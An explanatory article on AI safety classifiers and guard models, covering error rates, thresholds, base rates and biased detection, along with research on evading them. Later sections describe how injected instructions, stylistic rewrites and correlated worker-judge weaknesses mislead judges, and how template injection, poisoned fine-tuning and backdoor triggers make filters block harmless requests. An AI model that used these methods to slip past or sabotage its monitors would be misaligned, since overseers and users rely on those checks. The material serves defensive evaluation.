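# Security weaknesses and unequal treatment caused by AI safety classifiers and moderation layers

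## What are safety classifiers and moderation layers, and how do they decide?

A moderation layer is the set of checks that the operator of an AI service places around a model to block, alter or redirect harmful requests, answers and actions. Engineers also call these checks guardrails. They supplement the model's own safety training, which shapes how the model tends to respond in general. A guardrail inspects one particular request, answer or action while the service is running and returns a verdict, usually "allow" or "block". Someone who wants harmful output from a guarded service therefore has to get past both the training and the guardrails, as Wang, Ji and colleagues point out in *SoK* (2025), a survey of such filters.

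The checks range from simple lists of forbidden words to large language models. All of them can produce false positives, where the filter flags harmless content such as a nurse's question about a fatal dose, and false negatives, where it lets harmful content through. Much of the design of a moderation layer depends on how many errors of each kind the operator will accept.

### The path of a request

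Suppose someone types a question into a chatbot, and an input check examines the text before it reaches the model. If the check flags it, the service can return a stock refusal or, as Anthropic does with some of its models, pass the request to a less capable model (a fallback). Otherwise the model writes an answer, and an output check examines it before the user sees it, because a harmless-looking question can still produce a harmful answer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes this arrangement for ChatGPT's image generator. A monitor examines all text and images that go into the generator, blocks generation if any violates policy, and then examines the finished picture before the user gets it. Microsoft does much the same for text in its Azure OpenAI Service, running several classifiers on both the prompt and the answer.

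An operator can have a filter judge a few words at a time, a whole message or a whole conversation. A filter that judges each message separately can miss a harmful request that a user has spread over several. OpenAI offers developers moderation scores alongside a generated answer, but these arrive only once the answer is complete, so an application that displays the text as the model writes it may have shown all of it by then. OpenAI's service also doesn't block anything by itself. The model generates its answer as usual, and the developer's own code has to read the scores and act on them.

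An agent is a model that uses tools to open web pages, edit files and run commands. Agents need a further check because their actions can cause harm, such as deleting a folder, even when nothing they write is harmful. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that checks every action before the agent takes it. The check's input is the user's task, what the agent has read so far, the actions it has taken and the action it proposes. If the check blocks the action, the agent stops or looks for another plan.

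Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses such a check. By default, it used to ask users to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention to what they approve. Auto mode hands the approval to software. According to InfoQ (2026), one part inspects tool results and adds a warning if the content looks malicious, and another evaluates each action before it runs. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new auto mode tries to balance safety and speed* adds that the action classifier deliberately receives no tool results, to guard against malicious content in them, and that the user has to approve actions by hand again after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026), Anthropic announced auto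 mode as the default setting for most of its paid plans. In October it extended the change to most Claude apps.

### Rules, classifiers and guard models

The oldest kind of check is the rule-based filter, which uses fixed rules such as a list of forbidden words, web addresses or commands. It is still in use. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance*, for example, advises developers to block keywords and web addresses associated with child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Such a filter is fast and predictable, and anyone who can read the list can work out why a request failed. But because it only matches strings, it treats a forbidden word in a news report the same as one in a threat, and it misses threats that use no words on the list.

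Hash matching is the standard method for detecting known images of child sexual abuse. Software computes a digital fingerprint of each uploaded picture and compares it with the fingerprints of pictures that investigators have already verified. This method misses new pictures because their fingerprints are not on file. Organisations therefore add a classifier that estimates whether a new picture might be child sexual abuse material (CSAM), as Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues explain in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (2026).

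A safety classifier is a trained model that scores content for harm. Its developers collect thousands of examples, people label each one safe or unsafe under a written policy, and training adjusts the model until its scores separate the two groups. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that the policy itself is never part of the classifier's input. The classifier infers the boundary between safe and unsafe from what the unsafe examples have in common. It can therefore recognise a threat even when its wording is on no blocklist. It can also rely on features that merely accompanied the "unsafe" label in the training data, and it has to be retrained when the policy changes.

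OpenAI's current moderation classifier, omni-moderation-latest, for example, returns an overall flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, including harassment, hate, self-harm and violence. In OpenAI's documentation, a single frame from a war film gets a violence score above 0.8. The score is correct because the frame depicts violence, but nobody has done anything wrong. The classifier can also flag a model's refusal if it discusses the harmful thing it is refusing. For this reason, OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. Other flags are clearer mistakes, such as when a user reported on OpenAI's developer forum that the word "elimination" in a mathematics query had been flagged as self-harm and violence.

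The same service leaves some content unchecked, which a developer could easily overlook. Seven of the thirteen categories, including hate and harassment, work on text only, and an image submitted without text automatically scores 0 in them. A 0 can therefore mean either that the content is harmless or that the service did not examine it. The service does not classify audio. When an agent calls a tool, the service checks the arguments and results that appear in the conversation, but not the tool's name or description.

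A guard model is a language model used as a safety classifier. It reads the content and writes a verdict, sometimes after written reasoning. Early ones such as Meta's Llama Guard judge content against categories fixed in training. For that reason, Zhou and colleagues class Llama Guard as an ordinary classifier and keep the language-model label for filters that reason in writing. Several newer guard models take the policy as text along with the content. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, reads a policy written by the developer and the content to classify, then produces a chain of reasoning and a conclusion. A games forum can give it a rule about posts on cheating and later replace that rule without retraining the model.

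Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, from August 2026, presents a smaller guard model that skips the reasoning. The developer writes the policy as a yes/no question, for example whether the content promotes physical violence. The software then reads off the raw values, y and n, that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word and turns them into a score:

score = e^y / (e^y + e^n)

The result lies between 0 and 1, and the operator can treat it like any other classifier score. Producing one word takes little computing power, but written reasoning takes much more. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of its launches. It also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI itself combines the two methods in areas such as biology and self-harm, where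 a small, fast classifier picks out related content and a reasoning model reviews only that content.

A guard model can use context that a word list misses, such as whether a passage about poison belongs to a crime novel. But individual words can still mislead it. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which introduces a rival guard model, tested several established ones on harmless texts seeded with words typical of prompt attacks. Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian became more likely to flag the texts as the number of such words increased. No filter can check facts outside its input, such as whether a person who claims to be a nurse is one.

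### Scores, thresholds and the two error rates

To turn scores into decisions, the operator sets a threshold, and the filter flags any message that scores at or above it. In an invented example of ten messages, the four harmful ones score 0.95, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.30, and the six harmless ones score 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02. The harmless message at 0.70 might be a history student's question about a massacre.

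| Threshold | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 75% | 17% |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 100% | 33% |

The true positive rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of harmful content that the filter flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless content that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. No threshold in the example catches all four harmful messages and lets the history student's question through, because her question scores higher than two of them. Doing both would require a classifier that scores her question below all four.

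Neither rate is meaningful without the other, since a filter that flags nothing has a false positive rate of zero. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guard models on 1,445 prompts. The Llama Guard models came close to flagging nothing, passing 97–99% of the harmless prompts but catching only 4.5–21.8% of the harmful ones.

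The trade-off between false positives and false negatives remains when a filter answers in words. Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a middle label, "Controversial", between safe and unsafe. *PGuard* (2026) tested it in strict mode, which counts that label as unsafe. An operator who let such content pass would get fewer false positives and more false negatives from the same model.

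Thresholds can also become outdated. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes scores calibrated to reflect the likelihood that content matches a category, but OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model and warns that policies built on particular scores may need recalibration. A developer who chose a threshold of 0.7 last year may be running a stricter or looser filter today without having changed any code.

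### Why most flags can be wrong

For a person whose request the filter has flagged, the most important figure is how likely the flag is to be correct. That depends on both error rates and on how common harmful requests are, known as the base rate.

When harmful requests are rare, even a filter with low error rates can flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It would flag 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. Only about 1.9% of the flags would be correct, so a reviewer who checked them all would read more than fifty harmless requests for every harmful one.

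With b for the share of requests that are harmful, t for the true positive rate and f for the false positive rate, the share of correct flags, or precision, is

precision = t·b / (t·b + f·(1 − b))

Reducing false positives would improve precision far more than catching the remaining harmful requests. If the filter caught every harmful request instead of 95%, precision would rise only from 1.9% to 2.0%. If the false positive rate fell tenfold, to 0.05%, precision would reach 16%. Precision also depends on how common harmful requests are. If one request in a hundred were harmful instead of one in ten thousand, about two-thirds of the original filter's flags would be correct. The same filter can therefore perform well on a test set that is half harmful and still produce mostly false alarms among ordinary users.

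*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* treats recall as the critical measure for safety, on the grounds that missed harm is a greater risk than a false positive. That is often true of a single message, but the filter in the example misses 5 harmful requests and flags 5,000 harmless ones, so the argument holds only if one miss is worse than a thousand false positives. That may well be true of instructions for building a biological weapon, but it is hard to believe of rude language.

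Operators rarely publish precision on real traffic, but a figure is available for the CSAM image classifier that OpenAI released in November 2026 with *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* reports that human reviewers confirmed 72% of its flags on production images as new abuse material. OpenAI also estimates that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its present tool and find about as many abusive ones. The 72% precision is far above the 1.9% in the example. The difference could come from a very low false positive rate or from a stream of images in which abuse was less rare, and the figure alone doesn't show which. A platform where abusive uploads are rarer should expect a lower share of correct flags.

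Errors also accumulate for agents because the check runs at every step. The software security company Backslash Security cites Anthropic's published figures for auto mode, which give a false positive rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17% for actions that went beyond what the user wanted. If the 0.4% applies to each action independently, an agent that takes 200 harmless actions has about a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block. Claude then looks for another route, so most such blocks probably do little more than delay the task.

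### Which filters are current in late 2026

Most guard models that researchers compare are free to download, and new ones appear every few months. The scores below come from Mistral AI's own tests on text, reported in The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), with a maximum of 100%. For models other than Shieldstral, the entries on custom policies come from a table in *TRACE* (2026).

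| Guard model | Developer | Parameters | Accepts the operator's own policy | F1 on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | Mistral AI | 3 billion | yes | 84.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20 billion | yes | 84.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 8 billion | no | 84.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12 billion | no | 69.1% |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 9 billion | no | 54.7% |

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Safety reached 83.3% in the same tests. WildGuard, a 2024 model, is still a standard point of comparison, and *PGuard* used it in November 2026 alongside Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4.

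Such a ranking is not enough on its own to choose a filter. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* used a different set of texts and got a different ranking. A small Qwen guard model caught 84% of the unsafe content, while gpt-oss-safeguard (joint first in Mistral's tests) and the largest Llama Guard missed up to 75%. Part of the gap may come from the policy the testers supplied, since gpt-oss-safeguard judges content by whatever policy it is given.

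Qwen3Guard had the best overall accuracy of the ten models Young tested, but its score fell from 91.0% on published test prompts to 33.8% on 145 new prompts that he wrote. He suspects that the published prompts were in its training data. Many of the new prompts were also disguised as research or business requests, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from unfamiliarity and how much from difficulty. One of IBM's Granite Guardian models lost only 6.5 points on the same change, which suggests that difficulty is not the whole explanation.

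Among the commercial services, OpenAI's moderation endpoint is available for free, but its new CSAM classifier is open only to approved organisations. Microsoft builds filtering into its Azure service. Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores comments for toxicity, and researchers have long used it as a standard measure. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day and offers no direct help with migration. After that, researchers will not be able to use it to repeat older studies on new samples.

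### What a failing filter can damage

The most obvious failure is a wrong verdict. Filters make these mistakes by accident, as the error rates show, but an attacker can also cause them, for example through prompt injection. This is text placed in a model's input that the model treats as an instruction when it should treat it as data. A web page might contain a sentence, invisible to human readers, that is addressed to any AI agent that opens the page. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, ranks prompt injection as the highest-priority risk for applications built on language models, as Zhou and colleagues note. Prompt injection doesn't work on a word list, which follows no instructions, but it can work on a guard model, which is itself a language model and reads the same page as the agent.

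A filter can also reduce a service's availability. Attackers can use it for denial of service, an attack that stops legitimate users from using a system. They can make the filter flag legitimate content, or keep it so busy that it never returns a verdict.

Every operator therefore needs a rule for what happens when the filter gives no verdict. A system that fails open lets the content through, and a system that fails closed blocks it. Developers often make this choice in a few lines of code. When OpenAI's moderation step cannot finish, the developer receives an error instead of the scores. OpenAI's sample programs stop at that point, which amounts to failing closed, but a program that ignores the error and displays the answer anyway fails open. Zhou and colleagues point out that an attacker who can prevent a verdict on purpose gets past the check if the system fails open and shuts out legitimate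 users if it fails closed.

Filters put confidentiality at risk because they have to scan everything, including medical questions, business plans and private quarrels. Microsoft says that authorised employees may read prompts and answers flagged by abuse monitoring in its Azure OpenAI Service, to confirm or correct the classification. It says they use secured machines and need a manager's approval for access. Even with such safeguards, a stranger may read a harmless person's text when a false positive goes to human review. In the base-rate example, about 98% of flags are false positives.

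A filter can work exactly as its makers intended and still be unfair, because it errs more often with some people than with others. An average false positive rate of 0.5% could mean 0.2% for one group of users and 2% for another. The rate of missed content can also differ between groups. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the documentation of OpenAI's new CSAM classifier shows that its main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5–90.3% for the other racial groups reported. If the test images resemble those in circulation, the abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected.

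## Can the text being checked mislead the checker?

The text can mislead the filter because whoever writes it controls most of what the filter reads. An attacker can word a harmful request so that the filter scores it like a harmless one. Guard models are also vulnerable to prompt injection.

### When the filter and the model read a text differently

A filter examines every message, so operators prefer a small, cheap one. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which detects prompt injections, has 86 million parameters, according to *RAISED* (2026), while the models such filters protect usually have billions. In Help Net Security's *Why security teams cannot rely solely on AI guardrails*, Peter Garraghan, chief executive of the AI security company Mindgard, describes most guardrails as light classifiers tuned on curated examples, whereas the model they protect was trained on a far wider range of text. The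 model may therefore correctly interpret a roundabout request that resembles nothing in the filter's training data. A filter's preprocessing can also remove parts of a text that still reach the model.

Making the filter bigger doesn't reliably close the gap. In Young's evaluation of ten guard models, published in November 2025, Google's 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma correctly classified 62.4% of prompts, while the 9-billion version managed only 54.7%. The smaller model did better mainly by flagging more, which raises accuracy on a test set that is two-thirds harmful. Unfamiliar text affected accuracy much more than model size did. The table gives the accuracy of five of the ten models.

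| Guard model | 1,300 published prompts | 145 new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% |

The two columns are less comparable than they look because 500 of the published prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the new ones were. A filter that let everything through would score 38% on the first set and 7% on the second. Llama Guard's drop comes almost entirely from this difference. Working back from Young's totals, it caught about one in five harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard did get worse at catching harmful prompts. By the same calculation, it caught about 90% of the published ones and roughly a third of the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2, the steadiest model, caught about half in both sets. That is better than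 Qwen3Guard's result on the new prompts, but Granite Guardian also flagged a third of the harmless prompts, compared with 9% for Qwen3Guard.

Some of the new labels are debatable too. Young's examples of prompts that test a filter's limits include a customer's request for a late refund after a grandmother's death and a question about which household chemicals nobody should mix. His error table counts most of the prompts let through in those two categories as missed harm, though many operators would want their filter to allow them. Each score also has a margin of error of about 8 points because there are only 145 new prompts. None of this explains a fall as large as Qwen3Guard's. A score on a public benchmark shows how well a filter handles text like the benchmark's, so a buyer who expects other kinds of text needs to test the filter on unpublished prompts, including harmless ones.

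Young left out commercial services because their terms restrict adversarial testing. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares three large cloud platforms without naming them. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products and so gains if the platforms' own filters look inadequate. The team finished its tests before 10 March 2025. It used the same language model behind each platform's filters, set the filters to their strictest level, and submitted 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 prompts that had already drawn harmful answers from some model.

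| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked at input | Harmful prompts blocked at input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 53% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 91% |
| 3 | 13.1% | 92% |

Platforms 2 and 3 caught almost the same number of harmful prompts, 112 and 114, but Platform 3 blocked 131 harmless ones and Platform 2 only six. Mathematics questions made up 95 of those 131. Platform 3's strictness therefore gave its users very little extra protection, and a better classifier would help them more than a different threshold. Most of the harmful prompts that got past the input filters used role play to disguise the request.

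The harmful prompts came from JailbreakBench, a public collection that the filters' developers may have used in training. The 91% and 92% could therefore overstate performance as much as Qwen3Guard's 91.0% does. The comparison also has no results for the default settings, which many customers probably keep. Even with the input filters off, the model itself refused 109 of the 123 harmful prompts. The output filters caught 8 to 13 of the 14 harmful answers it gave, depending on the platform.

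### When the text becomes an instruction

Unlike a conventional program, which keeps its instructions apart from its data, a guard model receives both as one sequence of words. The policy usually comes first, then the text to judge, and the model computes its verdict from the whole sequence. Training makes the model likely to treat the second part as material to assess, but nothing in its construction guarantees this. The text can therefore mislead the model by including instructions addressed to it, because the model tends to follow instructions.

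*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard a policy and then a series of opinion texts, some of which contained prompt injections. To decide whether a text was trying to instruct a language model, the guard model had to read the instruction itself. Google's developers acknowledge the same difficulty in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). One of their defences is a classifier that looks for injections in material such as emails, and they list its own exposure to those injections among its weaknesses.

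Guard models sometimes answer a prompt instead of classifying it, even when the prompt contains no instructions aimed at them. In Young's tests, NVIDIA's Nemotron guard did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 in 11.1%. Young found these cases with software that flagged long, conversational replies, and checked a sample by hand. He suspects the behavior comes from the models' earlier training as general assistants. He also regards it as a new route to harmful content, but in most services the user probably never sees what the guard model writes. The missing verdict seems more dangerous in practice, because a system that fails open would let the original prompt through.

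A judge can also fail in the opposite way, by not following instructions that it should. Researchers use "judge" for any language model that labels text safe or unsafe, including purpose-built guard models and general chatbots given a grading policy. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) gave judges different definitions of safety and found that they mostly kept applying their own boundary between safe and unsafe. An operator who rewrites the policy may therefore change the verdicts less than expected.

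That finding suggests another explanation for one of Young's results. He tested five guard models with seven sets of instructions. Qwen3Guard's accuracy stayed between 85.8% and 86.8%, while the small ShieldGemma's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. Young takes Qwen3Guard's stability as a sign that it understands harm. It could equally mean that its instructions have little effect on its judgments, which would help it resist injected instructions but make it harder for an operator to apply an unusual policy.

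### When only the style changes

A change of tone alone can mislead some judges. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, took 300 harmful answers and 300 refusals from a public collection and added a fixed sentence or short passage before or after each one. The original text stayed identical, so any change of verdict had to come from the addition or from chance. To measure chance, they submitted the unaltered text to most of the judges three times and counted how often the verdicts disagreed.

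Additions to the text being checked rarely changed the verdicts of most of the eight judges. The main exception was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a general model given a grading policy. One addition reversed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts, compared with 0.5% disagreement by chance. A different addition reversed 12.3% of the correct "unsafe" verdicts from Llama Guard 4, a guard model that operators use in live services. No addition changed more than 1.2% of gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts, which is below that model's chance level of 1.5%.

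The size of the effect depended on what was added. Passages that changed only the tone, such as a disclaimer, reversed about 2% of verdicts by GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4. Passages that also made a claim, such as one about the text's purpose, reversed 5–6%. The harmful material was still there in full, though a judge might reasonably take a claim about purpose into account. Two people checked 100 of the reversals and confirmed 90 as the judge's mistakes. The other ten came from wrong labels in the original collection.

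Asking the judge again doesn't solve the problem. Taking the majority of three verdicts lowered GPT-4o-mini's error rate only from 19.9% to 18.2%, and Llama Guard 4 repeated nearly all of its errors every time. The general models tested were small, inexpensive versions, so larger ones may do better. The errors clustered in prose, and neither of the two vulnerable judges made any on answers about malicious software, perhaps because the code looks harmful whatever surrounds it.

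In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite entire answers as bullet points, news reports or stories, without trying to deceive the judges. Human annotators gave the new versions almost exactly the same labels as the old. But story form raised the share of harmful answers that the HarmBench judge missed from 12% to 36%, ShieldGemma's from 50% to 70% and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer harmful answers but flagged more harmless ones. Bullet points made almost no difference. The test used only 50 harmful answers, so WildGuard's increase represents five answers. Text added deliberately to mislead the judges caused more errors, and WildGuard, the most accurate of the four on unaltered answers, then classified every harmful answer as safe. The researchers work for Dynamo AI, which has a commercial interest in guardrails.

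*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a much larger figure from Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, who found that surface features, above all apologetic wording, shifted safety preferences by up to 98%. A preference is a choice between two answers, which a slight bias can change, so the figure doesn't translate into an error rate for a filter that judges one text at a time. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found that judges were more reliable on overt harm such as violence than on bad advice in regulated fields such as finance. The judges' consistency also varied with the language and style of the text, and different judges often disagreed about the same output. Together, the style studies suggest that sensitivity to wording is a defect of particular judges, which an operator can measure before choosing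 one.

Added text can also make harmless content look harmful, which gives an attacker a way to block legitimate users.

### Why worker and judge fail together

Many systems use one language model to do the work and another, the judge, to check it. If both are copies of the same model, they share the same weaknesses, so text that gets the working model to comply is likely to mislead the judge too. In *Same Model, Different Hat*, McCauley and Schulz (2025) reported that the same text could mislead both models in OpenAI's Guardrails framework, a set of checks for developers, without raising an alarm.

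McCauley and Schulz work for HiddenLayer, which sells AI security. Their post of 10 October 2025 shows that the failure can happen but not how often, and it includes no reply from OpenAI. The closest thing to a position from OpenAI is the framework's documentation, which makes developers responsible for appropriate safeguards. Zenity Labs' *Breaking down AgentKit's Guardrails* notes that developers can choose the judge model and its threshold, although Zenity, another security firm, objects to having any model judge another.

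A little arithmetic shows how much a shared weakness costs. Let p be the share of attacks that succeed against the worker, q the share that the judge misses, and ρ the correlation between the two failures, which is 0 if they are unrelated and, when p and q are equal, 1 if they always coincide. The share of attacks that get past both is

P(both fail) = p·q + ρ·√(p(1 − p)·q(1 − q))

Suppose each of them fails on 10% of attacks. If the failures are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both. That rises to 6% with a correlation of 0.56 and to 10% with perfect correlation, in which case the judge adds no protection.

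The 0.56 comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, who asked language models to pick the better of two answers and compared their mistakes. It is the average correlation between the mistakes of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies. On a set of safety questions, it was 0.60. The models made these mistakes on ordinary questions, so the example above only illustrates the scale. An attacker who searches for words that mislead both models could push the correlation higher.

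The problem is worse when the checker and the model it checks have a common origin. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. Two related Llama models did so 97% of the time. Across the study's datasets, models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to share more errors. Models used as graders also accepted wrong answers that matched their own, and in some cases this inflated the scores of models from the same family. A judge is therefore likely to be too generous to a related model in ordinary use as well as under attack.

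### Three ways to build a safer check

An operator can restrict the judge's output. A classifier that outputs only a number, such as Prompt Guard 2, can't answer the prompt the way Nemotron did. In the set-up that *RAISED* describes, Prompt Guard 2 scores each result that an agent's tool returns. If the safety score is below 0.5, the software replaces the whole result with a notice that it has removed the data, so the agent can lose an entire web page because of one suspicious sentence.

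A restricted output doesn't prevent the text from shifting the score. This matters most when the classifier is itself a language model. Google's Gemini classifier uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no", as Shieldstral does, yet its developers still list injection as a risk. They also concluded that such a classifier needs training specifically on spotting injections to produce few false positives. In the style tests, Llama Guard 4 was vulnerable even though it returns little more than "safe" or "unsafe", while gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons in writing, was not. Two models are too few to show that reasoning helps.

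As a second defence, the software can place markers around untrusted material and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection against agents, includes a version that encloses each file the agent reads in markers and then adds a reminder not to obey anything inside. The markers are still text in the same sequence as the untrusted material, so they work only as far as the model has learned to respect them, and the software has to stop attackers from writing their own closing marker.

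*Safety Reconstructed* separates the judged text from its context within the calculation itself, which is a firmer separation than a marker provides. An ordinary guard model reads the text and predicts a label. The paper's guard scores how well each label explains the judged text, given the surrounding conversation, and chooses the label that fits better. It may not resist text written to manipulate it, since the words of that text still determine the score.

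Zhou, Ye and colleagues provide the best measurement of what instructions can achieve. They reran GPT-4o-mini on the same answers and told it, in a shorter policy, to ignore tone and framing and look only for specific, usable harmful content. The share of reversed verdicts fell from 19.9% to 1.7%. The original policy had already included an instruction to grade content and not tone, so that warning alone had not been enough. The improvement can be reconciled with the finding that judges ignore new definitions of safety, since it is probably easier to direct a judge's attention to the content than to change what it counts as harmful. Operators can repeat the experiment at little expense, although a policy that works on one judge may do little for another.

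The third defence is to use a judge unrelated to the worker. The style tests directly support this, because the judges had different weaknesses. The addition that misled Llama Guard 4 on 12.3% of harmful answers misled GPT-4o-mini on only 1.0%. An attacker facing both would have needed something that misled both.

A judge from another company is not necessarily independent, as the correlation of 0.56 shows. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and warned of correlated failures when AI systems oversee one another. Using a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that the two kinds made many of the same errors, though it studied grading against a rubric and so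 is only indirect evidence about safety filters.

Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between leading commercial models and small open-weight ones (models that anyone can download), with an average correlation of 0.07. In the example with two 10% failure rates, that would let 1.6% of attacks through instead of 6%. The same researchers convert a panel of n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

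effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between pairs of judges. By this measure, the panel of ten open-weight judges, with a correlation of 0.21, provided as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges, and the three leading commercial models provided as much as 1.4. Adding five small models to six commercial ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

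The small models were more independent, but they were right only about two-thirds of the time. On general questions, the majority vote of the mixed panel of eleven was 91.5% accurate, slightly below the 93.3% of the three leading models alone. On the safety questions, the panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%, but a difference of ten answers in 300 could be chance. An operator who wants an unrelated judge should therefore compare the two models' mistakes on its own labelled examples, including some written by attackers, before assuming that a different brand makes the judge independent.

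## Can someone make a filter block legitimate users?

An attacker can make a filter block legitimate users by getting something into their requests that the filter mistakes for harm. The attacker is trying to cause false positives, rather than the false negatives that let harmful output through. An attacker who can do this reliably has achieved denial of service without having to slow the filter down, as attacks on a guard model's running time do. Filters also produce false positives by accident, but an attacker can aim them at a particular customer, website or task.

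A stricter filter can be easier to abuse in this way. In the earlier example of ten messages, the six harmless ones scored 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02. Suppose an attacker finds an addition that raises every score by 0.15. At a threshold of 0.90, the filter still passes all six. At 0.50, it blocks one message that would otherwise have passed, and at 0.25 it blocks two such messages. An operator who lowers the threshold to catch more harm also reduces how much an attacker has to raise a harmless message's score to get it blocked.

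### Short additions that block almost every request

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured how well such attacks work. They first published the paper in 2024 and revised it in April 2025. In their setting, the user's software combines each request with a prompt template, a stored text that holds standing instructions, and sends both to the service. The attacker alters the template. Let u be the user's request, t the template, g(t) the template with the attacker's addition, and f the filter, which returns 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. The attack succeeds on a request when

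f(u + t) = 0 and f(u + g(t)) = 1

The filter passes the user's original request but flags the same request with the attacker's addition. The attacker can't know what the user will ask, so the ideal is a single addition that gets any harmless request flagged.

The paper considers four threat models, which differ in what the attacker can access. In white-box prompt injection, the attacker knows the filter's weights (the numbers that training produced) and uses them to calculate an effective addition to the template. In black-box prompt injection, the attacker can only send queries and observe the answers, so they must find an addition by trial and error. Poisoned fine-tuning corrupts the model instead of the template. Fine-tuning is further training on a customer's own examples, and the attacker slips in harmless requests paired with refusals. A backdoor attack combines prompt injection with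 poisoning. The poisoned examples teach the model to refuse only when a trigger phrase is present, and the attacker then puts that phrase in the template.

The harmless requests came from public collections of general questions, programming tasks, mathematics, logic puzzles and reading comprehension. Zhang and colleagues kept the test requests separate from those they used to develop the attacks, and averaged each result over 20 attempts. They attacked three generations of Llama Guard, the small chatbot Vicuna, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. In Vicuna and the OpenAI models, the attack triggered the model's own trained tendency to refuse, not a separate filter. The table gives the share of harmless requests blocked when the prompt-injection text came at the end of the request. A dash means the paper reports no result.

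| Attack | What the attacker must reach | Llama Guard 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box prompt injection | template and filter weights | 98.8% | – | – |
| Black-box prompt injection | template | 85.1% | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Poisoned fine-tuning | training data | – | 57.4% | 2.3% |
| Poisoned fine-tuning with backdoor | training data and template | – | 77.8% | 12.5% |

The white-box additions against Llama Guard 3 averaged 40 characters. When the researchers allowed only English words, 30 characters were enough to block 97.4% of requests. When they also banned a list of toxic words, the average length rose to 49 characters but the success rate stayed about the same, at 97.6%, so a blocklist of such words would not have stopped the attack. Placing the addition at a random point in the request had a larger effect, reducing the success rate to 83.5%. Short requests were easier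 to block than long ones, presumably because the addition made up more of the text.

Newer versions of Llama Guard were more vulnerable to the attack. Averaged over the seven white-box settings in the paper, it caused the first version to block 75.5% of requests, the second 89.5% and the third 93.2%. Yet Llama Guard 3 was one of the most lenient filters in Young's tests. A filter can therefore be lenient on average and still be highly sensitive to particular words, so an operator can't infer from a low false positive rate that a filter resists this attack.

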